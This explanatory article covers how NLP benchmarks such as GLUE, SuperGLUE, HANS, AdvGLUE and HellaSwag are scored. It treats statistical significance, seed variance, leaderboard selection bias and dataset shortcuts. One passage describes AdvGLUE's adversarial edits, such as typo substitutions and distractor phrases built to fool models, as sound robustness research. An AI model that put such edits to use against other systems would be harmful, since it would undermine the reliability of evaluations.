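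Voting ignores the size of each lead, so a tenth of a point counts as much as ten points. The plurality rule left 25 of the 30 GLUE entries tied with another entry. Under the Borda rule, adding a new system can reverse the order of two older ones. When Rofin and colleagues built up the GLUE leaderboard one entry at a time, this happened to a given pair about eight times on average. It never happens with the mean, because each system's average depends only on its own scores.

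### Size and cost

None of these methods includes the resources a model needs to run unless someone adds them as a criterion. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) compares GLUE-style rankings with the needs of people who use the models. Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, but they are worse off when a model is larger, uses more energy or takes longer to respond. On a leaderboard, a gain counts only if it moves the model past a rival, and size, energy use and response time don't affect rank, so an entrant can run seven copies of a model on every question without being ranked lower for it.

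One example is a task on which a simple word-counting model scores 78%, an LSTM 81% and a BERT-based system 92%. A small model with 85% accuracy might be what many users need, but it would never lead the ranking, so there is little reason to submit one. People still build small models, such as DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of BERT's performance.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require entrants to report size, training time, energy use and speed, and let each user set the weights. Reporting alone may not change much, since by their own account most entries on SNLI's leaderboard were large models even though it listed model sizes. Weights have a stronger effect. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on GLUE and gave performance a weight of 0.4, computing cost 0.3 and a measure of social bias 0.3. DeBERTa had the best average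 performance, but DistilBERT came first under the weighted Borda rule.

### The case for a single number

*SuperGLUE* kept GLUE's unweighted average because it lacked a fair criterion for weighting the tasks. It aimed to provide a simple measure of progress that would be hard to game. Voting doesn't solve the weighting problem, since it usually gives every task one vote, however small its test set.

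A fixed formula also stops entrants from choosing the measure on which they do best. Dehghani and colleagues note that research on recommender systems has no agreed set of benchmarks, so researchers can pick datasets and test conditions that suit their own method. The average has drawbacks, but anyone can recalculate it from the published task scores, as in the WNLI example, and apply a different rule. That is a good reason to keep it as the headline figure, but it does little to justify treating a small lead as a finding.

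### SuperGLUE's submission rules

SuperGLUE's creators tightened the rules for entrants in 2019. GLUE allowed two submissions a day, and SuperGLUE added a limit of six a month. Entrants could still use any public or private data, with these exceptions:

- They had to use SuperGLUE's own copies of the datasets, because other public versions divide the examples differently.
- They could not use the unlabelled test questions while developing a system.
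- They could not use the dictionary data behind the labels of WiC, the word-sense task.
- They could not build a system that shares information between separate test examples, which rules out the kind of comparison that made QNLI easier.

The leaderboard also listed only papers that named and cited every dataset they used. This makes training on extra data visible, but the rules don't forbid it or restrict ensembles. An entrant could train a model on MNLI or SWAG before the target task, as SuperGLUE did for its BERT++ baseline.

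### Private testing on a live leaderboard

Limits on submissions matter because the best score from many attempts is partly luck. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranked models from these votes using a version of the Bradley–Terry model. Some companies could test many unreleased versions of their models there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

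If the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a company allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model.

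Several of the researchers, including Singh, worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and so an interest in the outcome. Anyone with access to the site could repeat the experiment with identical copies, so it doesn't depend on trusting their motives. The researchers recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

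## How large must a gap on GLUE be before it means anything?

The answer depends on the task. Among strong models, a lead of about 0.1 points is convincing on QQP, but a lead on WNLI must be about 5 points. Chance affects a score in two ways. The test set is a sample of questions, and a different sample would have given a different score. Fine-tuning also involves random choices, so two copies of a model trained on the same examples will answer some questions differently.

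### Uncertainty from a limited test set

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all possible questions of some kind correctly. Its score on n of them, drawn at random, varies around p with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy. RTE has 3,000 test questions, so at a score of 70% the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 3,000) = 0.0084, and the score is uncertain by about 1.6 points either way. WNLI has only 146 questions, so a score of 90% is uncertain by about 5 points, or seven questions, which moves the overall GLUE score by 0.5 points.

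### Why two models need a paired test

Two models on a leaderboard answer the same questions, and both tend to get the very hard or badly labelled ones wrong. The gap between their scores therefore varies less from sample to sample than their separate margins of error suggest. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right help show which model is better.

McNemar's test uses just those questions. If only model A is right on a questions and only model B is right on b questions, the test computes

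χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b).

If the models are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin toss, and χ² exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The invented example below compares two pairs of models on a test of 3,000 questions. In both pairs, A scores 91.0% and B scores 92.0%.

| | Pair that rarely disagrees | Pair that often disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,695 | 2,595 |
| Only B right | 65 | 165 |
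| Only A right | 35 | 135 |
| Both wrong | 205 | 105 |
| χ² | 30² / 100 = 9.0 | 30² / 300 = 3.0 |
| Probability of such a gap by chance | 0.3% | 8% |

The one-point lead is good evidence for the pair that rarely disagrees but weak evidence for the other. An unpaired test would give a probability of about 17% for both pairs.

McNemar's test works for accuracy but not for F1 or the Matthews correlation, which aren't simple averages over questions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends a randomization test for these. A program swaps the two models' answers on a random half or so of the questions, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one shows how easily chance could have produced it.

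GLUE's test labels are hidden, so entrants can run these tests only on the development sets, which for some tasks are much smaller than the test sets. The RTE development set has 277 examples.

### How often would a test detect a real improvement?

A real improvement can also go undetected on a small test set. Statistical power is the probability that a significance test detects a true difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card and colleagues give the example of a new model that is truly 2 points better than the old one. The test has 500 questions, and the two models agree on 90% of them. The new model alone is right on 6% of questions, and the old one alone on 4%. In simulations, McNemar's test detected the difference only about a quarter of the time.

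The quarter that succeeded also overstated the true gap, by a factor of about 1.9 on average, because with so few questions only an unusually large gap counts as significant. With 2,000 questions, the power rose to nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1.

A standard approximation gives the number of questions needed for 80% power:

n ≈ 7.85 × d / Δ²,

where d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right and Δ is the true gap in accuracy. For d = 0.10 and Δ = 0.02 it gives about 1,960, which matches the simulation.

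Card and colleagues applied the same reasoning to GLUE. They used the test predictions of ten systems to estimate how often two strong models agree, then calculated the smallest gap that each task could detect with 80% power against the best model of May 2020.

| Task | Smallest detectable gap | Average improvement claimed in papers | Best accuracy | Test questions (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
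| WNLI | 5.26 | 1.72 | 94.5 | 150 |
| MRPC | 1.62 | 0.63 | 92.0 | 1,700 |
| RTE | 1.23 | 3.89 | 91.7 | 3,000 |
| SST-2 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 97.2 | 1,800 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.67 | 0.97 | 91.6 | 9,800 |
| QNLI | 0.55 | 1.31 | 97.5 | 5,500 |
| QQP | 0.11 | 0.36 | 91.0 | 391,000 |

On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed improvement was too small to detect reliably. The average improvements on the other tasks include large early gains such as BERT's, so they overstate the gains likely from later models. When Card and colleagues predicted the next improvement on each task from past trends, only the one for QNLI was large enough to detect reliably. They suggested enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them.

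They also looked back at 57 claims of improvement in 14 papers, most of which reported no significance test on the test set. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% of the claimed gains would have been significant. They had the systems' answers but not the hidden labels, so they based these estimates on typical agreement rates.

The same table gives a rough threshold for the GLUE score. If errors on different tasks are independent, the detectable gap in the nine-task average is the square root of the sum of the squared detectable gaps on each task, divided by nine. The seven accuracy tasks alone give about 0.6 points, mostly because of WNLI, and CoLA and STS-B would add more. The nine leading systems at the start of 2022 scored within one point of each other, so the data could not support most of their ranking.

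As scores rise, detecting the same proportional reduction in errors takes more questions. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) compares an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%, each of which removes 5% of the remaining errors. By Card and colleagues' fit, two models disagree on about 12% of questions at 80% accuracy and under 2% at 98%. The formula then gives about 9,800 questions for the first improvement and 125,000 for the second, and only QQP's test set in GLUE is that large. Bowman and Dahl say the second takes about a hundred times as many questions, rather than thirteen times, which would be right if models disagreed equally often at both levels.

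### Variation between fine-tuning runs

All of this treats each model as fixed, but fine-tuning is partly random. The new classification layer starts with random weights, and the training examples arrive in a random order. A number called a seed determines each of these choices.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of random seeds by fine-tuning BERT-Large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the seeds. For each of the three smaller tasks, they paired each of 25 seeds for the starting weights with each of 25 for the data order, and for SST-2 they used 15 of each. The table gives development scores, with two published results for the same model.

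| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 625 | 625 | 625 | 225 |
| Standard deviation | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Best run | 91.4 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 95.1 |
| BERT-Large in the STILTs paper | 90.7 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 92.5 |
| BERT-Large in the RoBERTa paper | 88.0 | 70.4 | 60.6 | 93.2 |

The new layer holds only 0.0006% of the model's parameters, yet its starting weights affected scores about as much as the data order did. Part of the spread on the small tasks comes from failed runs, which did little better than always giving the most common answer. Scores varied far less on SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples.

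BERT's best MRPC score, 91.4, is higher than RoBERTa's 90.9, but BERT's is the best of 625 runs and RoBERTa's is the median of five. Dodge and colleagues present this as a warning about comparing reported scores. A researcher could easily make the same mistake by comparing the best of ten runs with someone else's only run.

### Variation between pretraining runs

Pretraining also starts from random weights and takes text in a random order, but repeating it takes far more computation. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-Base 25 times with different seeds. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They then fine-tuned each model five times on eight GLUE tasks.

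Two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model gave the same answer on 93.6% of MNLI examples but only 74.3% of RTE examples. When the pretraining seed differed too, agreement fell to 90.1% and 73.0%. Pretraining seeds mattered more on HANS, a set of NLI examples written to mislead models that rely on shared words. Accuracy on its hardest examples varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

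The released BERT that thousands of papers use as a baseline is one draw from this kind of distribution. It scored above all 25 of the new models on QQP and below them on SQuAD. The new models trained for twice as many steps, which may explain some of these differences.

Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap to handle both sources of chance together. A program draws a new set of pretraining seeds and a new set of test questions from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between two methods. It does this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the supposedly better method loses, and it estimates how easily chance could explain that method's lead.

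They used it to compare one million with two million steps of pretraining, with five seeds for each.

| Task | One million steps | Two million steps | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7 | 84.4 | 0.7 | Below 0.001 |
| RTE | 64.4 | 65.5 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| MRPC | 86.1 | 86.0 | −0.1 | 0.56 |

The gain on RTE is larger than the gain on MNLI but much less certain. Ignoring a source of random variation can make a result look more certain than it is. In a comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias, the p-value was 0.005 from resampling only the seeds, 0.053 from resampling only the test examples, and 0.13 from resampling both.

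### The bias in reporting the best of many runs

On GLUE's small datasets, Devlin and colleagues ran BERT-Large several times and submitted the run that did best on the development sets. In their experiments on model size, they averaged five runs instead. An average estimates what a typical run achieves, whereas the best result also depends on the number of runs.

If a share F of runs score at or below some value, the chance that the best of k runs will also score at or below it is Fᵏ. For example, if 90% of runs score 72 or less, one run has a 10% chance of beating 72, while the best of 20 has an 88% chance.

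Part of the winner's advantage on the development set is luck. Given the 74.3% agreement rate on RTE's 277 development examples, the difference between two equally good runs would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. The best of five such runs would score about 2.5 points above their average by chance. A separate test set removes this inflation, so Devlin and colleagues' single submission gives a fair estimate of the model they chose. Choosing the best of five still favours BERT over a rival that had only one run, because some seeds produce better models.

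Trying many seeds makes sense for someone who needs a good classifier, and Dodge and colleagues suggest starting many runs and stopping the weak ones early. But the resulting score is weaker evidence about the pretrained model, and so is the score of an ensemble of the runs.

### Half a point between two encoders in 2025

In the Ettin paper, Weller and colleagues report a GLUE average of 88.9 for their 150-million-parameter encoder and 88.4 for ModernBERT at a similar size. The gap between these rounded averages is 0.5, but it is 0.4 when calculated from the eight task scores. The table breaks down this lead and the one at the next size up.

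| Task | Ettin's lead, about 150 million parameters | Ettin's lead, about 400 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| SST-2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| MRPC | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| STS-B | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| QQP | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MNLI | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| QNLI | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RTE | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.35 |

More than half of the smaller Ettin's lead comes from CoLA. Its 1.8-point lead there in Matthews correlation corresponds to about eight of the 1,043 development sentences. By McNemar's test, a difference of eight sentences would be significant only if the two models disagreed on 16 or fewer. Sellam and colleagues found that even two runs from the same pretrained BERT disagree on 8.5% of CoLA, which would be about 89 sentences. On RTE, the smaller Ettin leads by one question.

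At 400 million parameters the CoLA lead disappears, and MRPC, which has 408 development pairs, accounts for most of the gap. Either a real advantage or noise on small datasets could cause this shift between tasks. Ettin's wins on seven of eight tasks at the smaller size are weak evidence that it is better, since two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

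Selection adds further uncertainty. For each model and task, Weller and colleagues tried 160 combinations of settings and reported the best score, so they used the same development examples to choose the settings and to measure the result. They also started RTE, STS-B and MRPC from the best MNLI model, so one lucky MNLI run could affect four tasks. Ettin could therefore be slightly better than ModernBERT, equal to it or slightly worse. Ettin's 4.2-point lead over BERT-Base is much more likely to be real, because it includes 3.8 points on MNLI, several times the smallest gap that MNLI can detect.

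### What a paper should report

A paper comparing two encoders should report the mean and standard deviation over several fine-tuning runs, say how many runs and settings it tried for each model, and include the runs that failed. If it reports a best score, it should give both models the same number of attempts and choose the best run on different examples from those used to compute the score. Dodge and colleagues' plots of the expected best score against the number of runs let readers compare models given the same number of runs.

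For each task, the paper should also give the number of questions that only one model got right, or release both models' development predictions so that others can count those questions. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power before running a comparison. Researchers who did this would know in advance that a half-point gain on MRPC won't be detectable.

Supporting a claim about a pretraining method takes several pretraining runs, which few groups can afford for large models. The billion-parameter Ettin models each took about 40 days to train on four GPUs. With one pretraining run per method, a paper can show that one trained model beat another, but not how much of the difference came from the method rather than the random seed.

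## Which shortcuts in GLUE's data let models score well without doing the task?

Researchers have documented two main shortcuts in GLUE's inference data, and MNLI has both. The wording of a hypothesis is often enough to predict its label, and a hypothesis made up of the premise's own words is usually entailed. QNLI's first release had a different flaw, which GLUE's creators removed. These flaws don't prove that a high-scoring model depends on a shortcut, and the results of experiments testing this differ by dataset.

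### Clues in crowd-written hypotheses

MNLI's hypotheses were collected in the same way as SNLI's, with workers reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) argues that workers developed habits for doing this quickly, and that each habit led to its own characteristic words. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men, the entailed hypothesis mentions "at least three people". The neutral one adds that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction says that she is "not taking money".

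| Label | Typical clue words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Replacing a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, favorite, because | Adding a detail or reason that the premise doesn't mention |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat | Denying the premise, or replacing its activity or animal |

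Some of these habits may come from SNLI's instructions. The example there about two dogs in a field uses "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and adds the purpose "to catch a stick" for neutral. "Cat" probably signals contradiction because many of the photos show dogs.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a single word points to a label:

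p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word).

SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a word that gives no clue to the label scores about 0.33 for each. "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction, "tall" 0.93 for neutral and "instrument" 0.90 for entailment. Most such words are rare, so a classifier has to combine many of them. Hypothesis length also helps, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

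### Predicting the label without the premise

Both groups trained partial-input baselines, classifiers that received the hypothesis without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, and Poliak and colleagues used a BiLSTM. The table gives their accuracy, and Poliak and colleagues' MNLI results are from the development sets.

| Dataset | Always the commonest label | fastText | BiLSTM |
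|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

MNLI's hypotheses reveal less about the label than SNLI's, perhaps because MNLI covers ten kinds of text instead of photo captions. Stronger models extract more of that information. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports 61.7% accuracy on MNLI for a large T5 model given only the hypotheses. The model's gain over always giving the most common label is about half of BERT-Large's.

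GLUE's other inference tasks leak less about the answer, as far as anyone has tested them. On RTE, the best hypothesis-only model that Elazar and colleagues trained scored 10.5 points higher than always guessing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues' classifier did no better than always giving the same answer on a pronoun dataset built like WNLI.

A high hypothesis-only score can come from real knowledge about the world rather than a fault in the data. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, Poliak and colleagues' classifier scored 86.6%, against 80.6% for the best published system. Among other things, it had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't, which is true but makes the premise unnecessary. By contrast, the link between "nobody" and contradiction reflects only how workers wrote the hypotheses.

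To find out how much the clues helped full systems, Gururangan and colleagues labelled test questions "easy" if fastText got them right from the hypothesis alone and "hard" if it did not. ESIM, the NLI system that SWAG's creators also used, scored 86.2% on MNLI's easy matched questions and 59.3% on the hard ones. The best of the three systems tested scored 87.6% and 64.1%. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such systems rely heavily on artefacts. Pairs with doubtful labels could also contribute to the gap, since they are likely to end up among the hard questions and any system would do worse on them.

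Deleting the easy questions wouldn't fix the dataset. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a clue to those labels. Easy questions also contain legitimate inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the clues across the labels.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

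Workers writing an entailed sentence sometimes just deleted words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. MNLI has a similar pattern, so a model trained on it can score better by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, regardless of meaning.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models rely on three versions of this rule. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise entails any sentence made from its words. Under the subsequence rule, it entails any unbroken run of its words, and under the constituent rule, any complete grammatical unit within it. HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and each rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs that test it. The table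 shows an example pair on which each rule fails, and the accuracy of a BERT-Base model fine-tuned on MNLI.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | BERT where the rule works | BERT where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
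| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Guessing between the two labels would score 50%, and the same BERT scored 84% on MNLI. It failed on every HANS pair in which the subject and object swap places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three older systems did about as badly or worse overall. People had more trouble with HANS than with MNLI, but their errors had a different pattern from the models'. Crowd workers scored 75% where entailment was the right label and 77% where it wasn't, and three linguists averaged 97%.

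Much of BERT's failure comes from its training data. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training set that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to answer "contradiction" for these pairs because of the missing negation and still apply the overlap rule elsewhere.

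When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI's training set, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could therefore learn the distinction, but its MNLI score barely reflects whether it has. Part of the improvement may come from memorizing templates. On another group's sentences comparing two animals, the extra training raised accuracy on pairs where word overlap is misleading from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The 16% in the table also comes from a single pretrained BERT. Sellam and colleagues' copies varied widely on HANS, so another copy could do noticeably better or worse.

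### The flaw in QNLI's first release

QNLI's flaw came from how the dataset's creators built the task. Wang and colleagues say only that the first release "could be modeled and solved" as an easier task, which suggests that a system had to be designed to exploit the flaw. BERT's results fit that reading. BERT-Large, which judges each question-sentence pair separately, scored slightly higher on the revised release than on the earlier one, so the revision gave no sign that its earlier score was inflated. The revision also didn't stop entrants from ranking the candidate sentences.

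### Scores on altered and shifted versions of GLUE

A model that relies on surface patterns should do worse when the patterns change and the right answers don't. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested this by altering questions from five GLUE tasks: SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. Its benchmark, AdvGLUE, combines 14 attack methods. Some replace a word with a synonym or a typo ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish"), some rearrange the sentence, and some add irrelevant text. For example, the added phrase "and false is not true" doesn't change the hypothesis's meaning but includes a word that often marks a contradiction in MNLI. AdvGLUE also includes questions people wrote to defeat models.

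The group generated its word and sentence changes against BERT and RoBERTa and kept only those that fooled both models and an ensemble of RoBERTas. Five workers then labelled each remaining example, and it was kept only if at least four chose the original label. Filtering removed about 90% of the generated examples, many of which had changed in meaning or also confused people. The test set has 4,978 questions.

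| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5-Large | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 92.7 | 60.9 |

ELECTRA, another encoder, has the best GLUE average of the six models but comes fifth on AdvGLUE. The size of the drops in score is a weaker guide to performance in ordinary use, because AdvGLUE kept only changes that had already fooled BERT and RoBERTa. BERT-Large scores 33% on AdvGLUE's version of SST-2, a two-label task, which is worse than guessing, because the examples were chosen to fool models like it.

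In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models on eight GLUE tasks (all except WNLI) and tested them on unaltered sentences from 15 other datasets with the same kinds of label. For example, a model trained on SST-2's film reviews had to classify reviews from Amazon and Yelp, and one trained on RTE was tested on HANS. The table gives a selection.

| | GLUE | GLUE-X |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.1 | 80.1 |
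| ELECTRA-Large | 89.2 | 74.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 87.8 | 71.6 |
| BERT-Large | 83.3 | 65.8 |
| T5-Small | 80.4 | 65.4 |

All 19 fine-tuned models in the main comparison scored lower on GLUE-X than on GLUE, by about 20% of their GLUE score on average, and none matched people on GLUE-X. BERT-Large led the much smaller T5-Small by 2.9 points on GLUE but by only 0.4 on GLUE-X. On most tasks, though, models that did better on GLUE also did better on GLUE-X.

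The human score of 87.1 appears to be Nangia and Bowman's average for all nine tasks. Their average without WNLI is 85.9, so people probably lost about 6 points rather than 7. Nearly half of people's 5.5-point lead over ELECTRA-Large on GLUE-X comes from the grammar task, where people scored 59.0 and ELECTRA scored 37.9. Scores can also fall for reasons other than shortcuts. Yang and colleagues took models trained on QQP's duplicate questions and tested them on MRPC's news paraphrases, and did the same in reverse, but the two datasets may differ in how similar two sentences must be to count as the same.

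Comparable figures for recent models are hard to find. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 separately, with examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used AdvGLUE's development set because the test answers are private. That set has only 121 MNLI questions and 78 from QQP, and a score of 80% on 78 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points. In August 2026, *aiXamine* reported results on ten tests of adversarial robustness, on which GPT-5 averaged 71.6, GPT-4o 62.6 and Claude 4.5 61.6. GPT-5's scores ranged from 47.1 to 90.1, so newer models still had weak spots, although stronger ones have since replaced all three. These averages can't be compared with AdvGLUE's because AdvGLUE covers only five tasks.

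### Do models given both sentences use the clues?

A partial-input baseline is a separate model trained without the premise. If it scores well, the data contains a shortcut, but a model trained on both sentences might still learn the intended task. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a person learning from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat when the premise is missing, but may do the task properly when it is included.

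They tested the idea on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SNLI. They chose test pairs that a simpler model had answered correctly from the hypothesis alone or by counting words, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox in a green field, and the edited one has her riding it through the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and get every edited pair wrong.

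RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when neutral became entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models do use the premise, though they acknowledge that strong artefacts sometimes override it.

Elazar and colleagues used a test that takes less effort and works on large datasets. They took the pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with one from a random other pair, and counted how often the model's answer changed. An unrelated premise should make the answer neutral, or "not entailment" on RTE. In one of the new pairs, the premise is about ancient settlers on the Ligurian coast and the hypothesis is about a senior executive's plan. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

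| Model | Fine-tuned on RTE | Fine-tuned on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 99.8% | 74.6% |
| BERT-Large | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 100.0% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 100.0% | 68.6% |
| T5-Large | 100.0% | 71.5% |

After training on MNLI, BERT-Large kept its answer for more than a third of the swapped pairs, so the hypothesis alone was often enough to determine the answer. After training on RTE, it almost never kept its answer. Prompting doesn't avoid the problem. On swapped MNLI pairs, GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its answers with no examples in its prompt, but only 62.0% with three examples per label, although the examples raised its ordinary accuracy.

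The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Srikanth and Rudinger worked on SNLI. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because a random caption often describes a similar person, so the swapped pair isn't reliably neutral. The swap test also misses the overlap shortcut. Two random sentences share few words, so a model that only matched words would change its answers and pass.

A high partial-input score is a poor guide to how a model behaves when given the full input. On SQuAD 2.0, models given only part of the input scored very well, yet models given all of it changed more than 97% of their answers after a swap. Accuracy can't show whether a model uses the full input either, and the clearest evidence comes from T5-Large. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs labelled neutral to its MNLI training data, the share of answers that changed after a swap rose from 71.5% to 99.7%,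 but its accuracy on MNLI's development set stayed at 89.3%.

Researchers still test for shortcuts by editing one part of the input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. It moves one cue in the record of the run and leaves the error in place, so any change in a model's answer must come from the cue.

### What a failed partial-input baseline leaves open

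A partial-input baseline that scores near chance doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts, because a pattern may be visible only when the premise and hypothesis are seen together. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) builds an extreme case by adding a code word to each premise and each hypothesis. The code word B in the hypothesis means entailment if the premise has A, contradiction if it has C, and neutral if it has E. Neither sentence alone gives away the label, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding any of the text.

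They then looked for such patterns in SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised the score to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the questions it had missed with the hypothesis alone. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". A person couldn't infer anything from that word, but children in SNLI's captions often smile at cameras, so the model correctly answered "contradiction".

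Wang and colleagues checked GLUE's diagnostic set for annotation artefacts with hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI. The classifiers scored near chance, and the group concluded that the set doesn't suffer from such artefacts. Always answering "entailment" would have beaten both classifiers, so the crowd workers' clue words were clearly of no use there. But this audit could find only clues in the hypothesis that carry over from SNLI and MNLI. It couldn't have detected a pattern that depends on both sentences, like the one Feng and colleagues found in SNLI.

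## Why was SWAG solved within months, and did HellaSwag fix it?

BERT solved SWAG in October 2018, two months after the benchmark appeared, largely because it could recognise machine-written endings, often without seeing the first sentence. HellaSwag came out in 2019 with more convincing wrong endings, and every model its creators tried scored below 50%. By 2026, some models scored about as high as people on HellaSwag, and tests published since 2025 show that models can still answer many of its questions from the endings alone.

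### What BERT needed to answer SWAG

After BERT-Large came close to human accuracy on SWAG, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated in *HellaSwag* how a model pretrained on books and Wikipedia had learned to complete video captions so quickly. They fine-tuned BERT-Large on altered versions of SWAG and tested each model on development questions altered in the same way.

| What BERT-Large had to work with | Accuracy |
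|---|---|
| The context and the four endings | 86.7 |
| The context, and endings with their words in random order | Above 76.7 |
| The four endings only | 74.8 |
| The endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4 |

In the shuffled versions, "sets her fingers on the keys" might become "keys her on fingers the sets". BERT was not pretrained on scrambled text, but it adapted during fine-tuning and lost less than 10 points. Even without the context or the original word order (last row), it scored slightly higher than the 59.2% that the best ELMo system achieved on complete questions.

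Without the context, BERT kept about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Trichelair and colleagues ran the same test independently and found about the same proportion. Their BERT scored 80.9% with complete questions and 70.0% with the endings alone. Both scores are lower than in the first test, perhaps because they used a smaller BERT. Their 80.9% is close to the 81.6% that Devlin and colleagues report for BERT-Base.

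The two groups interpret the results a little differently. Trichelair and colleagues take the 10.9 points that the context added as a sign that BERT had some understanding of the situations, while Zellers and colleagues call such models "rapid surface learners" that mostly pick up the style of a particular dataset. The endings-only scores show only that the endings contain clues, some of them legitimate. BERT's performance on shuffled endings is harder to explain as common sense, because much of the meaning of an event's description depends on word order, and BERT could mostly do without it.

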